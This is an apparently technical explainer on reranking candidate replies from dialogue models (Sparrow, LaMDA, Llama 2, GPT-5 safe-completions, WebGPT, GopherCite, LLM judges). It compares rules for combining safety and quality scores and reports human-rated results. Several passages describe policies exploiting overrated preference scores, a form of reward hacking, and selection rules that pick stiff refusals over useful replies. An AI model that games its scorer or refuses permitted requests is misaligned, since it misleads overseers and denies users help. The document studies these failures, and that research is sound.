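| Prompted, always searches | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 1,983 | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted, chooses | 0.70 (0.64–0.76) | 174 | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted@8 | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 345 | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised, chooses | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 286 | 84% | 48% |
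| Supervised@8 | 0.76 (0.72–0.80) | 364 | 91% | 69% |
| RL@2 | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 297 | 87% | 59% |
| RL@8 | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 220 | 84% | 66% |

With reranking, the rates were 19 points higher for the supervised model, 10 points higher for the reinforcement-learned model and 1 point higher for the prompted model. If the rated turns are independent, the 90% intervals for these gains are 13 to 25 points, 4 to 16 points and −6 to 8 points, respectively. The first two gains are therefore probably real, but the third could be due to chance.

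But these comparisons mix two effects, because reranking changes both how good each answer is and which questions get an answer with evidence. The prompted and supervised models marked "chooses" choose whether to search before they write a reply, while in the @8 versions the scores determine this afterwards.

This matters a lot for the prompted model. When it chose for itself whether to search, it gave evidence on only 70% of the turns that needed it. Those may well have been the easier turns, since its rate was 0.61 when it had to search every time. With reranking, it gave evidence on 88%. A straight line between the two earlier results predicts a rate of about 0.65 at that coverage, but the actual rate was 0.71. Selection may therefore have improved the answers by around six points, with harder questions offsetting most of the gain. This estimate is rough, but it fits the last column, where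 the prompted model gains 13 points over the version that chooses for itself.

The supervised model's coverage changed less, from 84% to 91%, so most of its gain probably came from better answers. It also had the most room to improve, with a rate of only 0.57 before selection.

The reinforcement-learned model gives the cleanest comparison, because RL@2 and RL@8 both use the scores to decide whether to include evidence. On a question that plainly needs a source, RL@2 has one reply with evidence and RL@8 has four, so the 10-point gain is roughly what choosing the best of four adds on such questions. Two things may have kept this gain smaller than the supervised model's. First, RL@2 already does some selecting, and its policy has already learned to write replies that the preference model scores highly. Second, reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which leaves less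 to choose from. The team penalised divergence from the original model to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward reply, but the replies may still have become somewhat more alike.

On this measure, reinforcement learning and reranking look more like partial substitutes than complements. Without reranking, the reinforcement-learned model leads the supervised one by 11 points. When both models' replies are reranked from eight candidates, the lead shrinks to 2 points, well within the margin of error, and in the last column the reinforcement-learned model falls slightly behind. A developer who cared only about supported answers could have skipped reinforcement learning and reranked the supervised model. The argument for doing both depends on the results for preference and rule-breaking.

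### What the 78% means

DeepMind describes the 78% as how often Sparrow gives a plausible answer supported by evidence when asked a factual question. But the paper's figure covers only the turns on which Sparrow gave evidence. Over all the turns that needed evidence, the rate is about 66%.

That lower figure slightly understates Sparrow's performance, since leaving out evidence is sometimes the right choice. In a test that included 100 conversational questions, Sparrow and the raters agreed over 90% of the time on whether a turn called for evidence. In 7% of cases the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, but about half the time they changed their minds after reading the reply. Glaese and colleagues found three common reasons for the remaining cases: Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, for instance on a medical question; the search results were poor and reranking had picked a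 reply without evidence; or the rater had mislabelled the turn.

The 78% also depends on the questions. The team tested Sparrow on 121 questions from the test set of GopherCite, an earlier system. They made Sparrow search every time and choose the best of four replies, and its rate was 54%.

A "supported and plausible" answer can still be false, so members of the team fact-checked 100 free conversations with RL@8 and 100 with the prompted model that never searches. They judged 82% of RL@8's answers to be true or mostly true, against 63% for the prompted model. Participants rated RL@8 trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, against 54% for the prompted model. The team set a minimum response time of six seconds for both systems so that speed would not sway the ratings. The two systems differ in search, training and reranking, so there's no way to tell from this comparison how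 much of the improvement came from selection.

The study also has no series of results for increasing N. The main tests compare eight candidates with one or two, and the four-candidate version used different questions and a different procedure. The results therefore can't show whether four candidates would have done nearly as well as eight, or whether selecting from sixteen would have begun to favour replies that the scorers overrate.

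### The rules on which Sparrow did not improve

Sparrow resisted probing better than the baselines on most of the 18 rules. The exceptions were the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes.

One explanation is that Sparrow's search often finds convincing web pages to back up medical or financial advice, and sometimes stereotyping opinions too, since the team did not block forums. This fits medical advice well, because the preference model rewards well-supported replies and so should score a dosage highly when a reputable page backs it. It fits less well for financial advice, which the team names as an example but which is not among the five failures.

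Another is a shortage of data. The team collected less data on some rules to protect the raters' well-being, and says these rules include all five.

The last concerns the people who supplied the preference data, many of whom had never done the rule tasks. They may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Someone who asks about a rash and gets a clear, well-sourced answer will probably like it, and may not know that Sparrow is supposed to refuse. The preference model would then learn to reward medical advice, and both training and reranking use its scores. In reranking, the other rule scores can also dilute the penalty for medical advice. Extra candidates would give the system more chances to find well-sourced medical advice that outscores a refusal.

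## LaMDA, Llama 2 and later work: other ways to combine quality and safety scores

Sparrow's formula averages 23 rule scores, which dilutes the effect of breaking any one rule. Most other systems use a single safety score. They filter out unsafe candidates, switch between the safety and quality scores, subtract a penalty, or multiply the two scores.

The savings example shows how these methods differ. Candidates A (recommends a specific fund), B (explains how funds differ) and C (refuses stiffly) had preference scores of +1.0, +0.2 and −0.5 relative to the average, or 0.73, 0.55 and 0.38 on Sparrow's scale from 0 to 1. Let each candidate's safety score $s$ be the lowest of its 23 rule scores, which is 0.05 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.99 for C.

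### Filter, then rank: LaMDA

LaMDA is a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters that Google presented a few months before Sparrow. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, trained the model both to write replies and to score them. It samples 16 candidates, discards those whose safety score is below a threshold $t$, and ranks the rest by a quality score $q$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \,:\, s_i \ge t} q_i$$

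The quality score is a weighted sum of the probabilities that a reply is sensible, specific and interesting, with triple weight on sensible. A threshold of 0.5 removes A regardless of its preference score, and B is then selected because it has the highest preference score of the remaining replies.

Human raters called 88% of the largest model's replies safe before this treatment and 95% after it. The share they called sensible rose from 80% to 93%, specific from 50% to 77%, and interesting from 16% to 23%. Thoppilan and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on dialogues that passed the same scorers, so these gains come from both training and selection.

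### Switch: Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2-Chat used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that a single model would have to learn both which reply is better and which prompts are hostile. Their accuracy figures suggest that the split mattered mostly for helpfulness. When raters found one reply significantly more helpful, the helpfulness model scored that reply higher 81% of the time and the safety model 65%. On the corresponding safety pairs, the safety model was 94% accurate and the helpfulness model 90%.

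The combined score uses one model or the other, never a mixture:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the savings question has no tag, A gets its safety score of 0.05, B and C get their helpfulness scores of 0.55 and 0.38, and B wins. If the question is tagged as risky, only safety counts, and C, the stiff refusal, beats B, the useful explanation, by 0.99 to 0.98. So on risky prompts the switch can select a much less helpful reply for a negligible gain in safety.

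On untagged prompts the opposite problem arises, because unsafe replies that score 0.15 or higher are ranked on helpfulness alone. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but these were only 55% of all the unsafe replies. Much of the protection therefore comes from the tags. Meta could tag a fixed set of training prompts in advance, whereas a live system would need a classifier to tag every message.

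Llama 2 used its reward models for training, not to choose among replies while a user waited. Touvron and colleagues give the switching formula as the reward for PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They also used rejection sampling, which applies best-of-N to produce training data. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several replies to each training prompt, the best reward model available at the time picked one, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates was 1.2 to 1.3, a finding that also applies to live reranking. The extra randomness probably offsets the loss of variety caused by training.

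### Penalty: a price on harm

A penalty rule gives each candidate a cost $c$, which is higher for more harmful replies, and chooses the largest value of

$$r - \lambda c$$

where $r$ is the preference or reward score and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of harm. Taking $c = 1 - s$ in the savings example, A wins if $\lambda$ is below 0.86, B wins between 0.86 and 70, and C wins above 70. The range that gives B the win is wide here because A is so clearly unsafe. In general, though, someone has to choose $\lambda$, and the right value depends on the scales of both models.

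Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate $\lambda$ from a limit $\tau$ on the average cost. Their starting point is a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original policy, whose average cost is at most $\tau$. For a given $\lambda$, the solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The best $\lambda$ then minimises

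$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \, e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta} \right] + \lambda \tau$$

The slope of this function is $\tau$ minus the average cost of the reweighted replies. If the average cost is above the limit, the slope is negative and $\lambda$ should go up. The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search finds the right $\lambda$ quickly.

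The team calibrated $\lambda$ on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, using 20 sampled replies per prompt. To allow for differences between these prompts and later ones, they repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and took a value near the top of the range. This took about two minutes. The results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, show what a stricter limit costs:

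| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost of selected replies |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Lowering the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 makes $\lambda$ ten times as large but reduces the average cost by only 0.14. At −4.50, selection is close to picking the least harmful of the 20 replies regardless of quality. No value of $\lambda$ reaches −5.00, because the model rarely writes replies that harmless.

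The calibration also errs on the strict side. With a limit of −3.50, no penalty was needed, since selection on reward alone already gave an average of −3.503. The calibration may be too strict partly because its derivation describes a reweighted policy, which best-of-20 only approximates. Chittepu and colleagues warn that $\lambda$ comes out too high if N is smaller than the number of replies per prompt in the calibration.

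The limit applies to the average cost, so a set of replies can meet it even if one reply is much worse than the rest. For example, nine replies with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +5 average −4, which meets a limit of −4. The number −4 also has no fixed meaning, because the cost model learned from comparisons. The team set the limit at −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen, a model from Alibaba.

The measured benefit of the penalty depended on the judge. According to two separate scoring models, best-of-20 with $\lambda = 0.6$ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't retrain the policy. With $\lambda = 0$ the replies were highly harmful, and with $\lambda = 2$ they were less helpful and only slightly safer. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, it rated all three settings about the same. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency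 to merge the two qualities. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring models come from the same research group as BeaverTails and may make some of the same errors as the models that selected the replies. Human ratings would have helped settle the question.

### Penalty only above a limit

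Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, charge nothing for harm below a limit $d$:

$$r - \lambda \max(c - d,\, 0)$$

With $d = 0.5$, neither B nor C is penalised, so C never ranks above B, however large $\lambda$ is. A ranks below B once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.8.

The paper proves a guarantee for each selected reply. If at least one candidate has a cost of at most $d$, and $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, then the selected reply's cost is at most $d + \epsilon$. The proof works only if rewards are never negative. If they run from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, as the paper elsewhere allows, $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$, because an unsafe reply's reward can then exceed a safe one's by up to $2R_{\max}$. The guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so it doesn't cover violations that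 the cost model misses.

In the test of this selection method, two policies each generated ten replies per prompt for 80 prompts, and a human expert reviewed the reply selected for each prompt. One policy was trained with Safe-RLHF, an earlier method with separate reward and cost models, and the other with the new method, CS-RLHF. The expert judged 49 of the selected Safe-RLHF replies safe (61%) and 76 of the CS-RLHF replies (95%). Of these safe replies, 44 from Safe-RLHF and 73 from CS-RLHF were also helpful.

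This comparison shows that one policy was safer than the other, but it doesn't show whether selection made either safer. Another experiment in the same paper gives weak evidence that selection added little. In it, people judged single replies from similarly trained policies on other prompts, and rated 64% of Safe-RLHF's replies and 94% of CS-RLHF's as safe. The samples differ and 80 prompts are few, so the results could miss a modest gain from selection.

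### Product: OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a reply's helpfulness score by its safety score. Severe violations get a safety score of 0, so the product is 0 however helpful the reply is. Borderline replies get an intermediate safety score. In the savings example, the products are 0.04 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.38 for C, so B wins. Sparrow's formula is also a product, but its diluted safety factor for A was 0.86.

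The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, so the policy can get a good reward even when it can't answer directly. C would score poorly because it is a stiff refusal, but a refusal that explained where to find a licensed adviser could score well.

Safe-completion training replaced training that taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. To compare the two methods, the team trained two otherwise matching models and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completions model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe replies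 scored more than a point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a scale from 1 to 4.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completions model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and preferred its replies for helpfulness 53% to 30%, with the rest tied. The share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower than for the refusal-trained model. This is good evidence for the training method as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product formula, because the example answers used in fine-tuning also changed. Yuan and colleagues did not test the formula for choosing among candidate replies.

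### Scoring errors and batches with no safe candidate

When the scores are right, all these rules prefer B to A, except the switch on risky prompts, which selects C. They differ more when a safety score is wrong or every candidate breaks a rule. The table shows the winner in four cases. In the second, the safety model partly misses A's breach and scores it 0.55. In the third, it raises a false alarm on B and scores it 0.40. In the fourth, the only candidates are A and a new reply, D, which clumsily hints at a type of fund. D has a preference score of −0.5 and a safety score of 0.12. Both penalties use $\lambda = 2$.

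| Rule | Correct scores | A's breach partly missed | False alarm on B | Only A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 0.5, then rank | B | A | C | none left |
| Switch, untagged prompt | B | A | B | D |
| Switch, risky prompt | C | C | C | D |
| Penalty on all harm | B | B | C | A |
| Penalty above 0.5 | B | A | A | A |
| Product | B | B | C | D |

A moderate error in a safety score matters most when it moves the score across a threshold. At 0.55, A passes the filter with no deduction and wins on preference. B stays ahead under the product and the penalty on all harm, because both still reduce A's combined score for its low safety score. Errors that leave a score on the same side of the threshold don't affect the filter, so its reliability depends almost entirely on how well the safety model separates replies near the threshold.

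The threshold also has to be in the right place. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe-RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled replies, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The model flagged all 534 unsafe replies but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, so a filter at zero would discard about nine in ten safe candidates. They attribute this to training on comparisons, which raises a harmless reply's cost whenever it is paired with an even more harmless one. Their own cost model, trained on individual safe and unsafe labels from the same data, flagged only 22 safe replies and missed 8 unsafe ones.

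A penalty on all harm avoids part of this problem. If the cost model adds the same amount to every candidate's cost for a prompt, each candidate loses the same number of points and the ranking stays the same. But the filter, the switch, the product and the penalty above a limit all depend on the absolute level of the safety scores.

When no candidate is safe, only the filter returns nothing, so the system needs a fallback message. The other methods return a reply that breaks a rule. Both safety scores are under 0.15, so the switch compares only safety and picks D. The product picks D narrowly, 0.045 to 0.037, and would have picked A if A had been slightly safer. Both penalties pick A at $\lambda = 2$ and D at $\lambda = 30$.

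Hostile prompts may often produce such batches. In 35% of the comparisons in Llama 2's safety data, both replies were unsafe. A developer could add a prewritten refusal to every batch so that at least one option is always safe. If the refusal scored the same as C, every rule in the table would choose it over A and D, though the penalty above 0.5 would do so only with a $\lambda$ of more than 3.3.

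The rules also differ in how much helpfulness they sacrifice. A filter loses no helpfulness when the most helpful candidate is safe. Otherwise, it loses the difference in helpfulness between that candidate and the most helpful safe one. A penalty only on harm above a limit behaves almost the same way when $\lambda$ is large. A penalty on all harm can reject useful replies over tiny differences in safety, as it does in the savings example when $\lambda$ is above 70. The product has no $\lambda$ to adjust, so a reply with half the safety score always needs twice the helpfulness score to tie.

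How a system turns many rule scores into one safety score can matter more than how it combines that score with quality. If the safety score used Sparrow's averaged rule factor instead of the lowest rule score, A's would be 0.86. A would then win under every combination rule in the table except the switch on risky prompts.

### Why some rules should count more than others

Taking the lowest score is one alternative to Sparrow's equal weights, but a single unreliable rule score can then cause a good reply to be rejected. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, ENCORE, which weights each rule based on how spread out its scores are. It measures spread by entropy, which is zero if a rule gives every reply the same score and highest if it gives all possible scores equally often.

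A language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, scored the replies in about 70,000 comparisons on ten safety rules. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which reply people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93. A likely explanation is that scores spread evenly over the whole range are often close to guesses. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

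and adds up the weighted scores. A rule whose entropy is 2 nats higher than another's gets about 37% of the other rule's weight.

On the safety portion of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, these weights gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random weights. Most of the improvement came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. The test used pairs of replies, so the gain when choosing among eight or more could be larger or smaller.

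Unequal weights could fix the savings example. In Sparrow's formula, each of the 23 rules has about 4% of the weight, and B would beat A if the rule against financial advice had about 10%. But weighting the rules by entropy might not give it that much. Almost every reply scores near 1 on the rule against threats, so that rule has very low entropy and would get a high weight, even though it doesn't help choose between replies about savings. A score that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect the ranking in ENCORE's weighted sum, but in Sparrow's formula it would take weight from the relevant rules and make the penalty for financial advice even smaller.

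Entropy also measures how reliable a rule's scores are, not how serious a breach is, so a developer would have to add separate weights for severity.

### Graded trade-offs or hard limits

One argument for graded trade-offs is that harm comes in degrees. A general overview of how thieves steal cars is less dangerous than step-by-step instructions, but a rule with only two outcomes has to treat the overview as either fully acceptable or forbidden. Graded scores can also make the unsafe replies that still occur less harmful. On prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues classed 15% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's, although the two models differ in much more than the reward. Safety scores are also uncertain, so it seems odd to treat 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites.

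The argument for hard limits is that helpfulness should never make up for a serious safety breach. If the preference model overrates a dangerous reply and the safety penalty is weak, that reply can still be selected. A limit on the average harm score has a similar weakness, since many harmless replies can offset a few terrible ones. Hard limits are also easier to verify, because a developer can check each selected reply's score against the limit.

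Pandit and colleagues provide some evidence for limits, though from training rather than selection. They trained policies with either an ordinary penalty or one that applies only when the average cost exceeds a limit. With the Safe-RLHF cost model, switching to the limit raised the share of replies that people judged safe from 64% to 70%. With their more accurate cost model, it raised that share from 75% to 94%, and the share that was both safe and helpful from 66% to 90%, so the stricter rule did not reduce helpfulness in this experiment. The gain was much larger with the better cost model, which fits the other evidence that a limit's effectiveness depends on the quality of the scores.

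A dialogue system can use both hard limits and graded penalties. A hard limit with a fallback refusal makes sense for threats or instructions for violence, where one bad reply can do lasting damage. A graded penalty is enough for needless repetition, since discarding an otherwise excellent answer would be worse than showing it. Financial advice falls in between, and a limit there has to be strict enough to stop harmful advice without also discarding acceptable advice. Even a well-placed limit can fail more often as N grows, because each extra candidate is another chance for the safety model to miss a violation.

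## WebGPT and GopherCite: how human-judged gains change with N

Sparrow's tests did not show what a larger N would have added. Two slightly older question-answering systems, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022), chose from up to 64 candidate answers, and people judged the ones chosen. Both systems used language models that are now several generations old, so the percentages below don't describe current systems. The way the gains changed with N and with the policy's training is still relevant.

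### How OpenAI chose N for WebGPT

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a text-only web browser. It searches, opens pages, saves quotations, and then writes a paragraph that cites them. Each candidate is a browsing session of up to 100 actions plus the answer, so two candidates for the same question may draw on different websites. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained the policy to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations and a preference model on about 16,000 comparisons.

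N competes with model size for compute. Sampling 64 answers costs roughly as much as sampling one answer from a model 64 times as large. The team varied both and looked for the combinations that gave the best answers for a given amount of compute. They found that it was generally efficient to sample several answers, but not too many, and settled on three systems:

| Policy size (parameters) | N | Parameters × N, relative to the smallest system |
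|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 1 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 68 |
| 175 billion | 64 | about 3,700 |

Model size and N rise together across these three systems, so we can learn little about the effect of N by comparing them. A more useful comparison is within the largest policy, where people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

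With 64 candidates, a perfect scorer's pick would win 98% of comparisons on score. The 68% is lower, as any win rate judged by people would be, and these raters agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points. If that gain is divided among the six doublings from N = 1 to N = 64 as it would be for normally distributed scores, the first doubling adds about 0.18 points and the last about 0.09. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the policy's parameters also added roughly 0.09. At N = 64, doubling N again would therefore have helped about as much as doubling the model's size, which may be why the efficient choice for the largest model was near 64. This comparison is rough because the trend with model size was noisy.

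### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with the same preference model helped less. People preferred the reinforcement-learned 175-billion-parameter policy to the supervised one 58% of the time, a lead of about 0.32 points. When training stopped, the reinforcement-learned policy was about 12 nats per browsing session away from the supervised policy, whereas best-of-64 is at most 3.17 nats away.

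Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. Best-of-64 uses far more compute per answer, and it can visit many websites and then judge what it found, which helps when search results are unpredictable. The preference model was also trained mostly on answers from supervised and best-of-N systems, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. The supervised baseline needed tuning too, and adjusting its training length and temperature closed much of its initial gap with reinforcement learning.

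Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N gave little benefit over best-of-N alone. Both methods optimize the same scores, so they are affected by the same scoring errors, and reinforcement learning also makes the candidates less varied. The final systems did not use reinforcement learning, though it was still somewhat useful when there was too little compute to sample many answers.

### Estimating every N from one pool

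Paying people to judge a new batch of answers at every N is expensive. Nakano and colleagues used a second preference model, trained on separate comparisons, in place of human judges. But simulating best-of-N once for every N from 1 to 64 would still take 2,080 answers per question, and one run at each N gives a very noisy estimate.

Their estimator reuses a single pool of $M$ answers. Sort the pool by the score used for selection, lowest first, and let $g_i$ be the second model's score for answer $i$. Now consider every possible batch of $n$ answers from the pool. Answer $i$ wins a batch when the other $n-1$ answers all come from the $i-1$ below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{M}{n}$ batches. The estimate is therefore

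$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, g_i$$

The estimator is unbiased because each batch is a fair random draw of $n$ answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the same method as considering all the subsets of the pool at once.

In an invented pool of four answers, the second scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, in the order of the sort. The selecting model has overrated the last answer.

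| n | Weights on the four answers | Estimated score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.600 |

Four answers are enough to compute the whole curve, including its fall after n = 2. The estimates are least reliable when n is close to $M$, because a pool of $M$ answers contains only one batch of size $M$. Averaging over many questions makes them more reliable.

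The method also depends on the accuracy of the second model. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too optimistic at much larger n, where selection would start to favor answers that both models overrate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) later measured this problem, using a stronger model in place of human judges.

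### GopherCite: two kinds of question

GopherCite's policy has 280 billion parameters and its preference model only 7 billion, so scoring adds little to the compute needed for an answer. The system retrieves up to ten pages from Google and writes each candidate from one page, cycling through the pages. Once it has used every page, further candidates draw on the same sources again, which may be one reason Menick and colleagues saw diminishing returns as N grew.

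GopherCite was tested on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and on 121 requests for explanations from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible, with margins of error at 90% confidence.

| Policy | N | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 1 | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
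| Supervised | 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 1 | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 16 | – | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Reinforcement-learned | 64 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | – |

Selection raised the rate by 14 to 30 points, and all four gains are larger than their margins of error, which are about 10 points. Reinforcement learning without selection added only about 10 points on each set. (Sparrow later reached 54% on the same ELI5 questions, choosing among four candidates.)

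The better policy to rerank, supervised or reinforcement-learned, differed between the two question sets. On Natural Questions, the supervised policy led by 5 points after selection, but that is a difference of six questions and could easily be chance. On ELI5, the reinforcement-learned policy did better at every N tested. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had reduced the variety of the answers, as in WebGPT, and point out that four-fifths of the reinforcement learning questions came from ELI5. The share of ELI5 questions fits the split between the two sets better, since a loss of variety alone should hurt on both.

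Natural Questions also left little room for improvement. The dataset's own human-written answers, shown with the Wikipedia passages that annotators had chosen as evidence, passed only 83.5% of the time, so the test can hardly show whether a system at 80% would gain from more candidates.

On ELI5, raters found a smaller share of the reinforcement-learned policy's answers plausible as N grew. The preference model may have given too much weight to good evidence and too little to whether the answer fitted the question. For example, one GopherCite answer had good evidence but didn't explain what was asked. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside, and quoted a page saying that. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

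The team chose N = 64 for one set and N = 16 for the other because these values got the best ratings when it compared different N. That comparison appears to have used the same test questions, so the best figures are probably slightly too high.

### Declining to answer

Ordinary best-of-N always returns an answer, even when all the candidates are bad. Menick and colleagues added a threshold $t$, so that the system replies "I don't know" if the winner's score is below $t$. Raising $t$ lowers coverage, the share of questions the system attempts. If the scores carry information about quality, raising $t$ also increases the share of attempted questions that get good answers.

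When the system attempted only 70% of questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions were supported and plausible, up from 80% when it attempted them all. On ELI5 the rate rose from 67% to more than 80%. Thresholds on the probability that the policy assigned to its answer worked less well than thresholds on the preference model's score, so the preference model added information beyond the policy's own confidence.

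When the system abstained on 30% of the questions in Natural Questions, 90% of its remaining answers were good. It therefore answered about 63 questions in 100 well, instead of 80, so it would have answered about 17 of the 30 declined questions well. By the same calculation, it lost about 11 good answers among the 30 it declined on ELI5. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

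The threshold $t$ also has to change with N. The best of 64 samples scores higher than the best of four from the same policy, so a fixed $t$ lets more answers through as N grows, including overrated ones.

A high-scoring answer can also be false, like Sparrow's answer about firemen. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59% of the answers selected from 16 candidates supported and plausible, but only 22% truthful and informative. This is partly because the system has to quote a source. For example, few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't give people wings, so the system has trouble finding support for the true answer.

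That a single threshold worked is slightly surprising, because preference scores have no common zero across prompts. The side task of predicting whether an answer is supported and plausible, which Sparrow later borrowed, may have made GopherCite's scores more comparable across questions. Declining to answer requires comparable scores because the same threshold applies to every question. Selection only requires ranking the candidates for one question correctly, so a scorer can be good at one task and bad at the other.

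### Good agreement overall, poor selection within a prompt

Developers now often ask a general language model to score each reply from 0 to 100. They may check this "judge" by correlating its scores with trusted ratings over a large set of replies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why that check can mislead.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidates: two from the same Llama 70B model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieved:

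$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best candidate} - \text{random pick}}$$

where each term is an average reference score. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge found the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

To see how both can be true, write each score as the average for its prompt plus the candidate's deviation from that average:

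$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Every candidate for a prompt has the same $\mu_x$, so only the deviations from it affect selection. But 74% of the variance in the judge's marks and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. Some prompts got better replies from every model, and the judge's marks reflected this. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge unable to distinguish between candidates for the same prompt could still have reached 0.41.

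Landesberg also derives a simple benchmark. If quality and scoring errors are normally distributed and no scores tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation $\rho$ for any N, so the gain is $\rho$ times a perfect scorer's gain. With $\rho = 0.27$, the candidate chosen from 32 is about 0.56 standard deviations better than average, the same gain a perfect scorer gets from two candidates.

Five judges tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts came fairly close to this rule:

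| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

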